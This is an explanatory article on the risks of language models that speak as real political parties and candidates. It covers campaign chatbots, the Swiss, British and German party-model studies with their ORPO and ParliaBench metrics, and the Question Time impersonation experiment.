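# Risks of AI models that speak as real political parties and candidates

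## How a language model comes to speak as a party or candidate

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Developers can prompt or train one to answer in the first person as a named politician or party, which makes it a persona model. Political scientists build persona models to simulate parliaments, and campaigns build them to text voters and sometimes to mock an opponent.

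In August 2026 a San Francisco voter could open the website ConnieChan.ai, pick the topic of public transit and get a reply that began "I do love a good delay". The bot was speaking as Connie Chan, a city supervisor running for Congress, who never said this. *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot* (Barmann, 2026) describes the site as a parody put up by the campaign of Chan's opponent. When asked about homelessness, which was not among the prepared topics, the bot replied that it was "simply not equipped to share my record on that one." *Scott Wiener Removes Connie Chan Chatbot After Backlash From Pelosi, Other Democrats* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Wiener took the site down the same week. Few visitors can have mistaken the bot for Chan herself, since its tagline was "Let's do nothing together". But without the jokes, the same kind of program gives fluent answers to almost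 any question in the candidate's first person, and the candidate has never seen them.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

The cheapest way to make a model speak as a particular politician is to describe the person in the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used a system prompt that told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to mimic a person in about 200 words of conversational prose and never state the person's name. The researchers then supplied a question from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, leaving the model to draw the rest from its original training. This worked for 112 panellists, about half of them politicians, and the researchers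 found no refusals when they read through the output. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used much the same method for members of that parliament, with either a Wikipedia summary or a short list of attributes such as name, age, birthplace and party. Prompting needs no training data and hardly any programming, and it costs only the fee for using the model. However, a model will write as smoothly for a first-time council candidate as for a party leader, even though it has probably absorbed a good deal about the leader and almost nothing about the candidate.

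Retrieval narrows that gap by looking up documents, such as a politician's past posts, and adding them to the prompt. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used a database of more than 3 million posts and reposts by members of Congress. An embedding model turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, so that posts on similar matters get similar lists. The program finds the member's old post whose list is closest to that of the text at hand and adds it to the prompt, below a system prompt that reads "You are U.S. congressperson" followed by the member's name. Helm and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, finish real tweets from their first 20 characters, and tested how well a simple classifier could tell the results from genuine tweets. Adding the member's name made the imitations harder to detect on average, and adding the old post made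 them harder still. For 16 of 100 members, the classifier did no better than at separating two batches of real tweets. That figure is somewhat generous, because the search compared old posts with the full tweet the model was meant to complete, whereas a live chatbot has only the voter's question to search with. Retrieval needs an archive, which for anyone in office is mostly public, and a programmer who can build a search index. The archive is easy to keep current, because the developer can add new speeches without changing the model.

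Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a chosen set of texts. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) fine-tuned five models on 447,778 speeches from the British Parliament. The models had between 6 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. To save memory, the paper used QLoRA, which compresses the original parameters, leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training took only two passes through the speeches on A100 chips, which anyone can rent by the hour. A university department or a modest campaign could afford this, but may not have enough data. *ParliaBench* left out every affiliation with fewer than 1,000 speeches, which cut the number of affiliations from 28 to 11. Someone also has to clean the texts, match each speaker to the right party at the right date, and run the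 training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) used fewer texts, about 100,000 comments from Swiss candidates, and trained the model to prefer a party's own comment over a rival's.

A model can learn a manner of speaking from far less text than it needs to learn a party's positions. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) found that 100 examples were enough for fine-tuning to beat a system prompt at making a model sound conversational, and one of the models had only a billion parameters. Those examples taught the model how to talk, but not what a party thinks about pensions. It therefore seems quite possible to build a persona that sounds like a party or candidate well before it gets their positions right, and voters will notice how it sounds before they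 notice whether its positions are accurate.

Developers often combine these techniques. The fine-tuned Swiss model's system prompt also names the party, and a campaign could add retrieval as well. Campaigns don't need the skill in-house. Companies now train bots to sound like candidates and rent them out, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, and one of them, Convos, was aiming for more than 100 campaigns in 2026, up from 10 the year before. Subtext, a text-messaging company, sells a product built around a ready-made "candidate persona".

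### Four harms

Persona models can mislead voters about who is speaking, about what a party wants, or about both. It helps to keep four harms apart:

- Impersonation means presenting generated words as if the named person or party had produced them. Herbold and colleagues did this deliberately: people in their survey read generated answers under the panellists' real names, and learned the truth only at the end.
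- A misattributed position is a policy view ascribed to a party or candidate who does not hold it. When Stammbach and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as the SVP, Switzerland's right-wing party, it endorsed tuition vouchers for poor pupils, which they rated as far from the party's stance.
- A synthetic campaign message is campaign material that a model wrote or rendered. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, had chatbots text voters before the November 2026 election, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports.
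- Generated text misread as official is a mistake on the reader's side, and nobody need have intended it. Somebody could copy a speech from the 27,560 that Koniaris and colleagues generated and released, and a reader could take it for the parliamentary record. In the released file the model's name sits in a separate field from the speech, so anyone who copies the speech alone leaves the notice behind.

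Any of these can occur without the others. Disclosure, meaning a notice that content is AI-generated or that the user is talking to a machine, corrects a voter's belief about the source but not about the policy. If ChatGPT's answer for the SVP were labelled "AI-generated", the voter would still get the wrong idea of where the party stands on vouchers.

An imitation can also be taken for the candidate when it gets the policy right. Herbold and colleagues checked 50 generated answers whose content survey participants had judged different from the speaker's real answer, and found that 13 took a different stance. That works out to roughly 13 percent of all 520 answers. The estimate rests on a small sample and assumes that none of the answers judged similar or neutral took a different stance, but even if the true share were double, most of the generated answers would not have contradicted the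 speaker. Those answers still appeared under the speaker's name, though the speaker never said them.

People disagree about whether a synthetic campaign message is harmful when it is accurate, labelled and approved by the candidate. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and that a disclaimer makes it a lot better but defeats the original purpose of the medium. His criticism warrants some skepticism because he sells a competing service. Tom Carroll of Convos, who has an interest on the other side, describes its bot as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", one that replies within 30 seconds in any language. The case against a synthetic message is much easier to make when it also misrepresents the candidate's position. PolitiFact examined an AI advertisement by the group Citizens for Sanity that made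 it look as if James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, supported "changing the gender of all your offspring". Talarico had said in an interview that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

### Who makes the persona

The relationship between the maker and the person imitated determines who consented, and it strongly indicates who has a reason to get the answers right.

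When a candidate's own side builds the chatbot, it has the candidate's consent and wants the persona to be accurate, or at least flattering. Parsi, who told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", called the decision to use chatbots probably the most complicated of the campaign. But agreeing to use a chatbot doesn't mean approving each sentence it produces. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, an organizing and fundraising company for progressives, warned in the NPR report that chatbots can give false information and that users can lead them into saying horrific things. If a chatbot does either while speaking as the candidate, the candidate has to answer for words that nobody on the campaign reviewed.

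An opponent builds a candidate's persona without consent and wants it to look bad. The candidate's real record can be enough for this. Much of ConnieChan.ai's output concerned votes that Chan had really cast, such as one against a bus lane on Geary Boulevard. The distortion came from the mocking first person and the choice of topics, with prompts like "Blocking Housing" but none on homelessness.

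Third parties, such as researchers and information services, are not trying to elect or defeat the person they imitate. They usually work from public material, which they can use without asking. Voters may never see their personas. For example, Helm and colleagues used theirs to predict votes in Congress, and suggest that activists and lobbyists could use the predictions to decide which senators to contact. General-purpose chatbots also belong in this group, since a user can turn one into a persona model by asking it to answer as a party. They reach many more people than any research project. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots have been getting voting facts wrong, and cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots.

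People other than its makers can also use a persona. Koniaris and colleagues state that their work is for research and education, and that users must clearly identify the generated speeches as AI output. But they released open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the maker's oversight. If a campaign used one without labelling the speeches, the researchers would have no technical means of stopping it and might well have no way of knowing.

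### How text differs from faked video

Public worry about AI in elections has mostly been about deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, audio or video of real people. Legal definitions differ, and many leave out text. In the Texas race, KEYT reports, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, ran an advertisement with a deepfake of Talarico speaking. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small type for about three seconds near the start, and again while the figure spoke. Voters and reporters see the same footage in an advertisement like this, so a reporter can time the label and a fact-checker can check each claim against the record.

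A persona model has no script to check and will answer whatever the voter asks, including questions on which the candidate has never taken a position. Its answers to those questions cannot be accurate because the candidate has no position for them to match. Unlike a deepfake, whose producer has to choose the false statement in advance, a chatbot can make a false statement in reply to an ordinary question that nobody on the campaign thought of.

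The AI persona also replies to voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains that older campaign texts gave a block of information and a link, while Convos sells back-and-forth conversation about the candidate. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another such firm, told NPR that it had sent two and a half million texts in 2026 and held more than 20,000 conversations. By Santalucia's figures, 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and 10 to 20 percent of those go on for ten texts or more. These people are at most one recipient in fifty, but they are the most exposed to the persona, and their exchanges sit on private phones where no journalist or rival campaign will see them. These exchanges also get the least human review. According to the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, a person almost always writes the opening message, and the AI takes over when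 the voter responds.

Finally, text has no face or voice to examine. In a fake video or recording, people may notice that the lips and sound do not match, or that a familiar voice has the wrong rhythm. The traces in generated prose are statistical. Herbold and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's answers used phrases like "I think" far less often than the real panellists did, drew on a more varied vocabulary and repeated more of the question's words. These differences did not lower survey participants' judgments of the answers' authenticity. A detection program did better, with 89 percent accuracy, but on answers of about 200 words. A campaign text may be only a sentence or two, which gives a detector much less to analyze and the recipient even less to go on. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political messages a day, told NPR that even when an AI claims to offer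 good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

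## Party models trained on Swiss candidates and British MPs

A model of one politician can copy that person's words, but a party has no single voice, so whoever builds a party model must first decide whose words count as the party's. Stammbach and colleagues chose comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had submitted to an election website, and Koniaris and colleagues chose speeches from the UK Parliament. In *Llama meets EU* (2024), Chalkidis and Brandl made party-specific versions of Meta's Llama and found that these moved substantially towards the parties' positions. Stammbach and colleagues went further by training their model on the differences between parties, and other researchers have since given the method a harder test than its creators did.

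### Pairs of comments from rival parties

The website, smartvote, is a voting advice application, which compares a voter's answers to policy questions with those of parties or candidates. Before each national election, candidates answer 30 or 75 yes-or-no questions from a team of political scientists and can add a comment explaining each answer. About 85 percent of Swiss candidates have a profile, and one voter in five consults the site. Stammbach and colleagues took about 100,000 comments from the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections, roughly three quarters of them in German and most of the rest in French.

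The comments are short and often blunt. One candidate, asked about subsidies for health insurance, wrote that the state "must invest massively more in combating rising poverty". Other comments leave the candidate's position unclear. A candidate asked about cutting welfare benefits for large families and young adults replied only that it was important to look at the individuals concerned, which could support either a yes or a no.

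Each training example starts with a prompt that tells the model it is a Swiss policy advisor, names a party and a language, and asks for an opinion on one of the questions. Two real comments on that question follow, both in the same language. The preferred comment comes from a candidate of the named party and the rejected one from a candidate of another party. For example, if the prompt names the right-wing SVP, the preferred comment is from an SVP candidate and the rejected one might be from a Social Democrat.

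Party membership supplies the label, so nobody had to grade 100,000 comments. But this method treats a rival party's comment as a wrong answer even when the two parties agree. If the Social Democrats and the Greens agree completely on a climate question, the training would still make the Greens' reasons less likely when the model speaks for the Social Democrats. A model trained this way could sound more distinctive than the party is.

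### The ORPO training objective

The training method is odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), introduced by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) in *ORPO*. It addresses a weakness of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which only raises the probability of the texts the developer wants. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers alone, the probability of the rejected answers rose too, because the model was learning the general style of the conversations, which the rejected answers shared. By the same logic, a model trained only on SVP comments partly learns to write like a Swiss candidate of any party.

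ORPO therefore adds a second term to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = supervised term + λ × odds-ratio term

The supervised term is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the preferred comment and log is the natural logarithm. The second term uses the odds ratio R, which is the odds of the preferred comment, P / (1 − P), divided by the odds of the rejected one. The term is −log σ(log R), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This simplifies to log(1 + 1/R).

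Suppose the model gives the SVP candidate's comment a probability of 0.3 and the rival's 0.2. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the odds ratio is 1.71 and the term is 0.46. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, the odds become 1 and 0.11, the ratio rises to 9, and the term falls to 0.11. If the model gave both comments the same probability, the term would be 0.69, and if the first two probabilities were reversed, it would be 1.00. The term is therefore large when the model confuses the parties and close to zero when it clearly distinguishes them.

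These probabilities would be far too high for whole comments. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.3, a comment of ten tokens has a probability of about six in a million, and one of forty tokens about one in a billion trillion. ORPO avoids this by averaging the log-probabilities over the length of the text, so both comments have a P of 0.3. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on methods of this family, calls this a form of length regularization. Without it, the shorter comment would nearly always look more probable, whichever party it came from.

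The weight λ is small. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the supervised term contributes 1.20 to the loss in the first case above, and the odds ratio adds only 0.05. Training is therefore mostly imitation, with a mild correction from the rival's comment.

### What the Swiss model got right

Stammbach and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in this way and tested it on questions from the 2023 survey that had not appeared in the earlier ones, so the model had to infer each party's view. Given the same kind of prompt, ChatGPT wrote nearly identical paragraphs supporting tuition vouchers when answering as the Social Democrats, the centre-right FDP and the SVP. The trained model's FDP answer was "The cantons are responsible for providing schools", and its SVP answer rejected extra help for low-achieving pupils.

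The researchers measured the overlap between two parties' answers by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words in either. The trained model's average overlap was 0.24, roughly half of ChatGPT 3.5's. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current chatbots. Low overlap is also only desirable where the parties disagree.

A second measure, MAUVE, compares a batch of generated text with a batch of human writing, and a higher score means a closer match. The ORPO model scored 0.64 against real candidates' comments. The same Llama model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 0.38, so the rejected comments seem to have helped a good deal. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.24 with the bare prompt and 0.49 with a few examples added, so even without fine-tuning it beat the supervised model. However, text may also score higher on MAUVE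 for being as short and blunt as the candidates' own, which gives voters no information about policy.

The human evaluation comes closer to testing the policy. An annotator with a degree in political science compared pairs of answers and preferred the ORPO model's about 60 percent of the time. To check the annotator's judgments, the researchers and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 items at length and settled on a gold standard. The annotator's agreement with it was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.84 when ties were excluded. The sample was small, though the team took unusual care over each item.

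The paper's breakdown of why answers lost is less favorable to the ORPO model than the headline result. It covers 68 comparisons that involved the model and did not end in a tie. In 35 of them, the losing answer was inaccurate. The ORPO model won 60 percent of these, which means it gave the inaccurate answer in about 14. In another 27, the losing answer was less nuanced, and the ORPO model won 44 percent. With the remaining six split evenly, it won about 36 of the 68, or 53 percent. This may differ from the headline figure of 60 percent because the two figures treat ties differently.

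### Balanced information as the goal

Stammbach and colleagues were worried that people would get political information from biased chatbots, and did not set out to imitate the SVP. When they had ChatGPT take the smartvote survey, seven of its twelve closest matches were candidates of the Green Liberals or that party's youth wing. A model that gives each party's view accurately would be one remedy, because another model could then combine the views into an overview.

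They tried this by having GPT-4o summarize answers on equal opportunities in education. GPT-4o wrote from ChatGPT's answers that there was "a broad consensus among major political parties" and that vouchers had support across the spectrum. It wrote from the trained model's answers that some parties wanted more from the state while others thought schools were a matter for the cantons. The summary of ChatGPT's answers is arguably worse than a single wrong answer, because it reads as neutral and misstates several parties' positions at once.

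The paper describes three options for makers of language models. A model could refuse anything that might shape political beliefs, always give a broad overview, or speak from a declared political leaning, as long as its maker is fully transparent about the leaning or the user can choose it. Stammbach and colleagues see their party model as one way to build the third kind, but they warn that it hallucinates and advise against commercial use.

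Disclosing a chatbot's political leaning helps most when the leaning is general. Readers who know that a chatbot has a conservative slant can discount what it says. But a chatbot that claims to give the SVP's view encourages readers to attribute its answers to the party, so a wrong answer does more damage than it would without that claim.

### Predicting a politician's answers

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained model picks the same answers as the politician. They trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates on 48 of the candidate's smartvote answers and tested it on 12 others. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with ORPO under the settings that Stammbach and colleagues had used, matched the candidate 59 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Supervised fine-tuning reached 67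 percent. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning worked best for this model, reaching 71 percent. In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes a short rationale and gets a reward when its final answer matches the candidate's.

This experiment differed from the Swiss one, in which Stammbach and colleagues pooled thousands of comments by party. Each model here learned from one person's 48 answers, and ORPO may suit the larger task better. Still, the result suggests that a method can be good at reproducing how candidates write but poor at predicting what they would decide.

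The German part of the study is closer to a party model. Berdoz and colleagues trained models on the positions of six parties in the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application, using between 646 and 760 questions per party. They then tested the models on 30 questions from a different questionnaire. Llama trained with ORPO answered 57 percent of them correctly, and the best method reached 75 percent. Even the best of these party models therefore misstated the party's position on about one question in four, and a voter reading the answers could not tell which ones were wrong.

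On the Swiss data, every training method did worse for centrist and right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones. The obvious explanation is the known left-leaning tendency of language models, so Berdoz and colleagues reversed every answer and trained again, which turned right-wing candidates into left-wing ones. These became easier to predict, but not as easy as the original left-wing candidates. Left-wing views may therefore be inherently more predictable, at least from this survey. Whatever the cause, a party information service built on such models would misrepresent some parties more than others.

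A model can justify a correct answer with a reason the politician would never give. The answer from a model trained on a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because they might compromise the country's policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, an argument the researchers thought unlikely to come up in that debate. The answer from a German party's model agreed that same-sex marriage was a good thing and then called for more areas free of prostitution. Voters would read these reasons too, but accuracy scores measure only whether the yes-or-no answer is correct.

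### ParliaBench and its two political scores

Koniaris and colleagues had more text than the Swiss team. They used speeches from the parliamentary record, given by 1,901 speakers between January 2015 and July 2022. The prompt gave the model a party, its political orientation, a topic, a debate title and a chamber. Five small open models each wrote speeches from the same prompts before and after fine-tuning with QLoRA.

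The researchers screened the speeches before scoring them. Each speech had to pass nine automatic checks, including ones for refusals, repetition and straying off topic, and the researchers regenerated a failed speech up to three times. They then kept only the prompts on which all ten versions of the models had succeeded and dropped speeches with incomplete ratings, which left 27,560 speeches. The untrained models failed the checks more often than the trained ones. Without the checks, the models would probably produce somewhat worse speeches than the results describe.

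The researchers devised two scores to judge whether a speech sounds like the right party. Both measure how similar two texts are by comparing their embeddings. Party Alignment compares a generated speech with the average embedding of all real speeches from the party it should sound like, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Political Spectrum Alignment does the same for positions from far left to far right, which it numbers from −6 to +6. The program finds the position whose average speech is most similar to the generated one, and then reduces that similarity according to how far the position lies from the expected one:

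score = similarity × (1 − distance / 12)

A speech written for Labour, which the dataset classes as centre-left, might come out most similar to the centre-right average, with a similarity of 0.60. If the two positions are four steps apart, the score is 0.60 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.40. A speech that landed in the correct place with a similarity of 0.40 would get the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish a speech with the wrong politics from one that merely has an unusual subject. Party Alignment measures only how similar a speech is to its own party's average. A Labour speech with a similarity of 0.58 to Labour's average and 0.61 to the Conservatives' would still score 0.58, which is close to what the trained models' Labour speeches averaged.

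| Model | Political Spectrum Alignment, before and after | Party Alignment, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Yi 6B | 0.34 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.58 |

Koniaris and colleagues report the gains as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For Political Spectrum Alignment, d ranged from 0.14 for Mistral to 1.05 for Yi. For Party Alignment, it was 1.22 for Yi and 0.10 for Qwen, while Mistral's score fell slightly. Yi gained most, but it also started lowest on both measures. After training, every model except Mistral had nearly the same scores, which suggests that the speeches mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers do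 not report what genuine speeches would score, so it is hard to say how good these results are.

The position scale is also a weaker measure of ideology than it appears, because three of its labels each apply to a single party in this dataset. Only the Conservatives are labelled centre-right, only the Greens are labelled left, and only the Democratic Unionist Party of Northern Ireland is labelled right. A speech therefore counts as right-wing if it resembles what 15 Northern Irish politicians said.

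A third check used another language model as a judge. One of its six ratings was for whether a speech fitted the party's typical positions, which is the closest ParliaBench comes to testing policy. But the judge, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, could rely only on what it had learned about British parties in training. No human evaluated the speeches, and Koniaris and colleagues say they did not check facts against the parliamentary record.

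### Typical language and official position

A party sets out its official position in its manifesto, conference resolutions and leaders' statements. In the Swiss comments, individual candidates explain their own answers, and many of those candidates never won a seat. When a question divides a party, candidates on both sides write under the same party name, so the trained model can present either view as the party's.

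British speeches have the same problem. In one sample from *ParliaBench*, the trained Llama model, in the role of a Conservative, generates the claim to have "long campaigned against our membership of the European Union". Many Conservative MPs could have said this, but their prime minister campaigned for Remain in the 2016 referendum, early in the period the speeches cover. The sentence is typical of the party's language but contradicts its government's policy for part of that period.

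A party's language also depends on whether it is in power. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) describes a classifier that guesses a speaker's party from a speech. It found that coalition partners came to sound more alike, while opposition parties came to sound less like the governing ones. When the classifier was wrong, it often assigned speakers to their coalition partner. In Britain, the Conservatives were in government throughout the period *ParliaBench* covers, so much of what the models learned as Conservative language is the language of ministers. In the best-scoring speech from the trained Gemma model, the speaker tells an opponent that he is "absolutely right" and then defends proposals that "were consulted upon very extensively last year". Labour has been in government since July 2024, but a Conservative model trained on these speeches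 may well keep answering questions as a government minister would.

The data go out of date in other ways too. The dataset has no category for Reform UK, which won five seats in 2024. Stammbach and colleagues note that parties may have changed their stance since the comments their model was trained on, and say that how to update for this is an open question. This may have happened in Berdoz and colleagues' study, where adding more training questions improved the models of every German party except the FDP. They suggest that the FDP's positions had shifted between 2021 and 2025. If so, the older answers trained the model on views the party had since dropped.

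The evidence is mixed on whether models do worse for small parties, which supply less text to learn from. Koniaris and colleagues found that results for minor parties varied more from model to model, and they excluded the smallest parties by setting a threshold of 1,000 speeches. But on average the trained models scored 0.58 on Party Alignment for the Greens, who supplied 0.4 percent of the speeches, and 0.55 for the Conservatives, who supplied 59 percent. This probably reflects how the score works more than how good the models are. Nearly 800 Conservatives spoke on all kinds of subjects, so no single speech closely resembles their average. The Greens' 1,992 speeches came from only three people, so a high score mostly means that a generated speech resembles theirs, and the supposed party model comes close to imitating individuals.

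Neither score detects false statements. The trained Mistral model, again speaking as a Conservative, generated the claim that 2018 marked 70 years since both the atomic bombing of Japan and the founding of NATO. The correct figures are 73 and 69. Such mistakes are easy to look up. Checking the trained Qwen model's best-scoring speech would take more work. It thanks Lord Collins, a real Labour peer, for tabling an urgent question and endorses his comments on the detention of a lawyer. If he never made those comments, the model impersonated one politician and misattributed words to another.

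A model trained on manifestos would at least learn from a party's official words. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) trained personas on the manifestos of the Flemish parties that formed a government after the 2019 election. A model turned each manifesto promise into a citizen's question and a first-person answer, so that the persona would say "we will" rather than "the party proposes". The rejected answers argued from an opposing ideology or stayed noncommittal, so the training penalized neutrality. Whenever a persona spoke, a retrieval system supplied the relevant manifesto passages.

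Van Mulders and colleagues had three of these personas negotiate a coalition agreement on 22 policy areas, three times, and used another model to trace each provision back to its source. About 29 percent of the provisions had no basis in any manifesto, including a target of 1.15 percent of national income for education. That share excludes genuine compromises, which the tracing put in a separate category. No human checked the tracing, so the exact share is uncertain. The researchers also compared the results with the real agreement of 2019, and most of what had no counterpart there was invented detail such as budgets, percentages and deadlines. This kind of error is more worrying than the number of errors, because a precise figure makes a promise sound official.

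### Public models and the request to label them

Koniaris and colleagues released their models and run a public demonstration page where visitors can generate a speech by choosing a party, a topic and a chamber, without any programming. They ask users to label the output as AI-generated, but the training works against this request. Among the published samples from the untrained models, Yi's speech for Labour on food waste ends with the words "Speech generated by AI assistant." None of the samples from the trained models has such a line. This one example could be chance, but the automatic judge gave its highest authenticity ratings to speeches it could not tell from real ones, and Yi's average on that rating rose from 3.0 to 6.1 out of 10 with training. Speeches from models that score higher on this rating have a greater need for labels.

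The request is hard to enforce. The release uses a Creative Commons licence that requires people to credit the makers when they share the material, but it is doubtful that this covers new speeches the model writes. The companies behind the underlying models set their own terms, but they would first have to discover a breach. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, could remove them, but not the copies people had already made. Keeping the models private would also have achieved little, because Stammbach and colleagues and Berdoz and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone who can rent the hardware can train a similar model. Van Mulders and colleagues ran theirs on consumer machines.

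The remaining target for enforcement is whoever publishes the text. A regulator or a social network can act against a campaign that posts an unlabelled speech under a party's name, because the campaign, unlike an anonymous account, is identifiable and has something to lose.

There is still a good case for releasing such models and data. Berdoz and colleagues found the weakness on actual positions by testing ORPO under the Swiss team's settings, which they could do because those settings were public. A company that sells candidate chatbots has no comparable reason to let outsiders measure how often its product misrepresents the candidate.

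## The Question Time experiment and other imitations of named politicians

The tests of party models measured how closely generated text matched a party's language or its answers to a questionnaire. They involved hardly any readers, and Koniaris and colleagues used only software to judge the text. Herbold and colleagues came closer to testing impersonation by examining whether people who read an invented answer under a public figure's name believe that figure gave it.

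### 520 real answers and 520 generated ones

On the BBC's *Question Time*, a studio audience questions a panel of politicians and other well-known people about the week's news. The researchers took 520 answers from 112 panellists in 30 episodes between June 2020 and November 2021, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions in each panellist's place. They checked that a reader could follow the real answers without the rest of the debate. The non-politicians included business people, journalists, doctors and writers, and the main results combine them with the politicians.

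In June 2024, shortly before a British general election, 948 adults filled in the survey. The researchers recruited them through the online platform Prolific as a representative sample of the country, and told them only that the questions and answers came from *Question Time*. They then assigned each participant at random to one of three tasks:

- Some participants saw a question, the speaker's name and a single answer, either real or generated. They rated how authentic, coherent and relevant it was on a five-point scale.
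- Others saw the real and the generated answer side by side and chose which was more authentic, coherent and relevant. They also rated how similar the two were in content.
- The rest saw a single answer with the speaker's name and a short biography, the same Wikipedia paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had worked from. They rated whether the answer came from that speaker. For some of the real answers, the researchers had swapped in the name and biography of another panellist, chosen at random.

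### How large the differences were

The generated answers scored higher on every measure, but the preprint and journal versions of the paper use different statistics to report the size of the difference. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, the 2024 preprint by Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, uses Cohen's d, as Koniaris and colleagues also did. The journal version of July 2026 uses the rank-biserial correlation, r, which suits a five-point scale better but is less intuitive.

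Calculating r for paired ratings starts with subtracting the real answer's rating from the generated answer's in each pair and ranking the differences by size, ignoring their direction. If there were four pairs, with differences of +2, +1.5, −1 and +0.5, the ranks would be 4, 3, 2 and 1. The ranks in favor of the generated answers would add up to 8 and the ranks against them to 2, so r would be (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. It would be 1 if the generated answer were rated higher in every pair, and 0 if the two rank totals were equal.

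| What participants saw | Authenticity: r (d) | Relevance: r (d) | Coherence: r (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.55 (0.66) | 0.82 (1.23) | 0.84 (1.25) |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 (0.22) | 0.79 (0.84) | 0.87 (1.04) |
| One answer, name and biography | 0.25 (0.28) | – | – |

An r of 0.55 means that about 78 percent of the total rank weight favored the generated answers. The corresponding d of 0.66 means that, if the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen generated answer would outscore a randomly chosen real one about 68 percent of the time. The preprint called this difference medium and the journal version calls it large because they apply different measures, with different conventions, to the same ratings.

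The lead in authenticity shrank by about half when participants saw both answers, and by slightly more when they had a biography. The survey's wording may explain part of the drop with a biography. Participants who saw one answer without a biography rated the statement "The response to the question is authentic", which someone who doesn't suspect a machine could take to mean that the speaker sounds sincere. Those with a biography rated a much clearer statement, "The response to the question came from the speaker described above." The r of 0.25 from the clearer wording is therefore probably the better estimate for impersonation, and it is a small difference. But even an r of zero would be worrying, because it would mean that readers believed the invented answers as readily as the real ones.

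Some answers appeared under a random panellist's name to test whether readers would believe anything printed under a well-known name. Real answers scored higher under the right name than under a random panellist's (r = 0.39, d = 0.46), and generated answers under the right name beat the mismatched ones by more (r = 0.59, d = 0.71). So participants took account of who was supposed to be speaking. They may not have needed to know much about the person, though, since the biography they were shown would often have been enough to spot a Labour politician's answer under a Conservative's name. They were about as confident in their ratings of mismatched answers as in their other ratings.

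### Answers the speaker did not give

The generated answers often differed in content from what the speakers had said. Participants who compared them side by side judged 255 of the 520 pairs, or 49 percent, dissimilar and about a third similar. (A summary by the University of Passau, where the researchers work, rounds the first figure up to "more than half".) Similarity was only weakly correlated with how authentic the answers seemed (−0.16), and if anything the generated answers seemed slightly more authentic when they departed from what the speaker had said. Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, called this "particularly problematic" because it would allow targeted misinformation about a speaker's views.

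The researchers read 50 pairs with dissimilar content. The model took a different stance in 13 of them, while another 21 differed only in how they argued the point.

In another 14 pairs, the model addressed the question and the panellist dodged it, which extrapolates roughly to about 14 percent of all the answers. The reverse happened only twice. The researchers did not count these as differences in stance, since a speaker who avoids a question has not taken one. But politicians often avoid questions on purpose, for example because their party has not settled its position. A generated answer to such a question can commit them to one, and a voter who checks it against the broadcast will find no statement that contradicts it. The model's tendency to answer directly probably also helps explain why it scored so well on relevance.

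### How far the objections go

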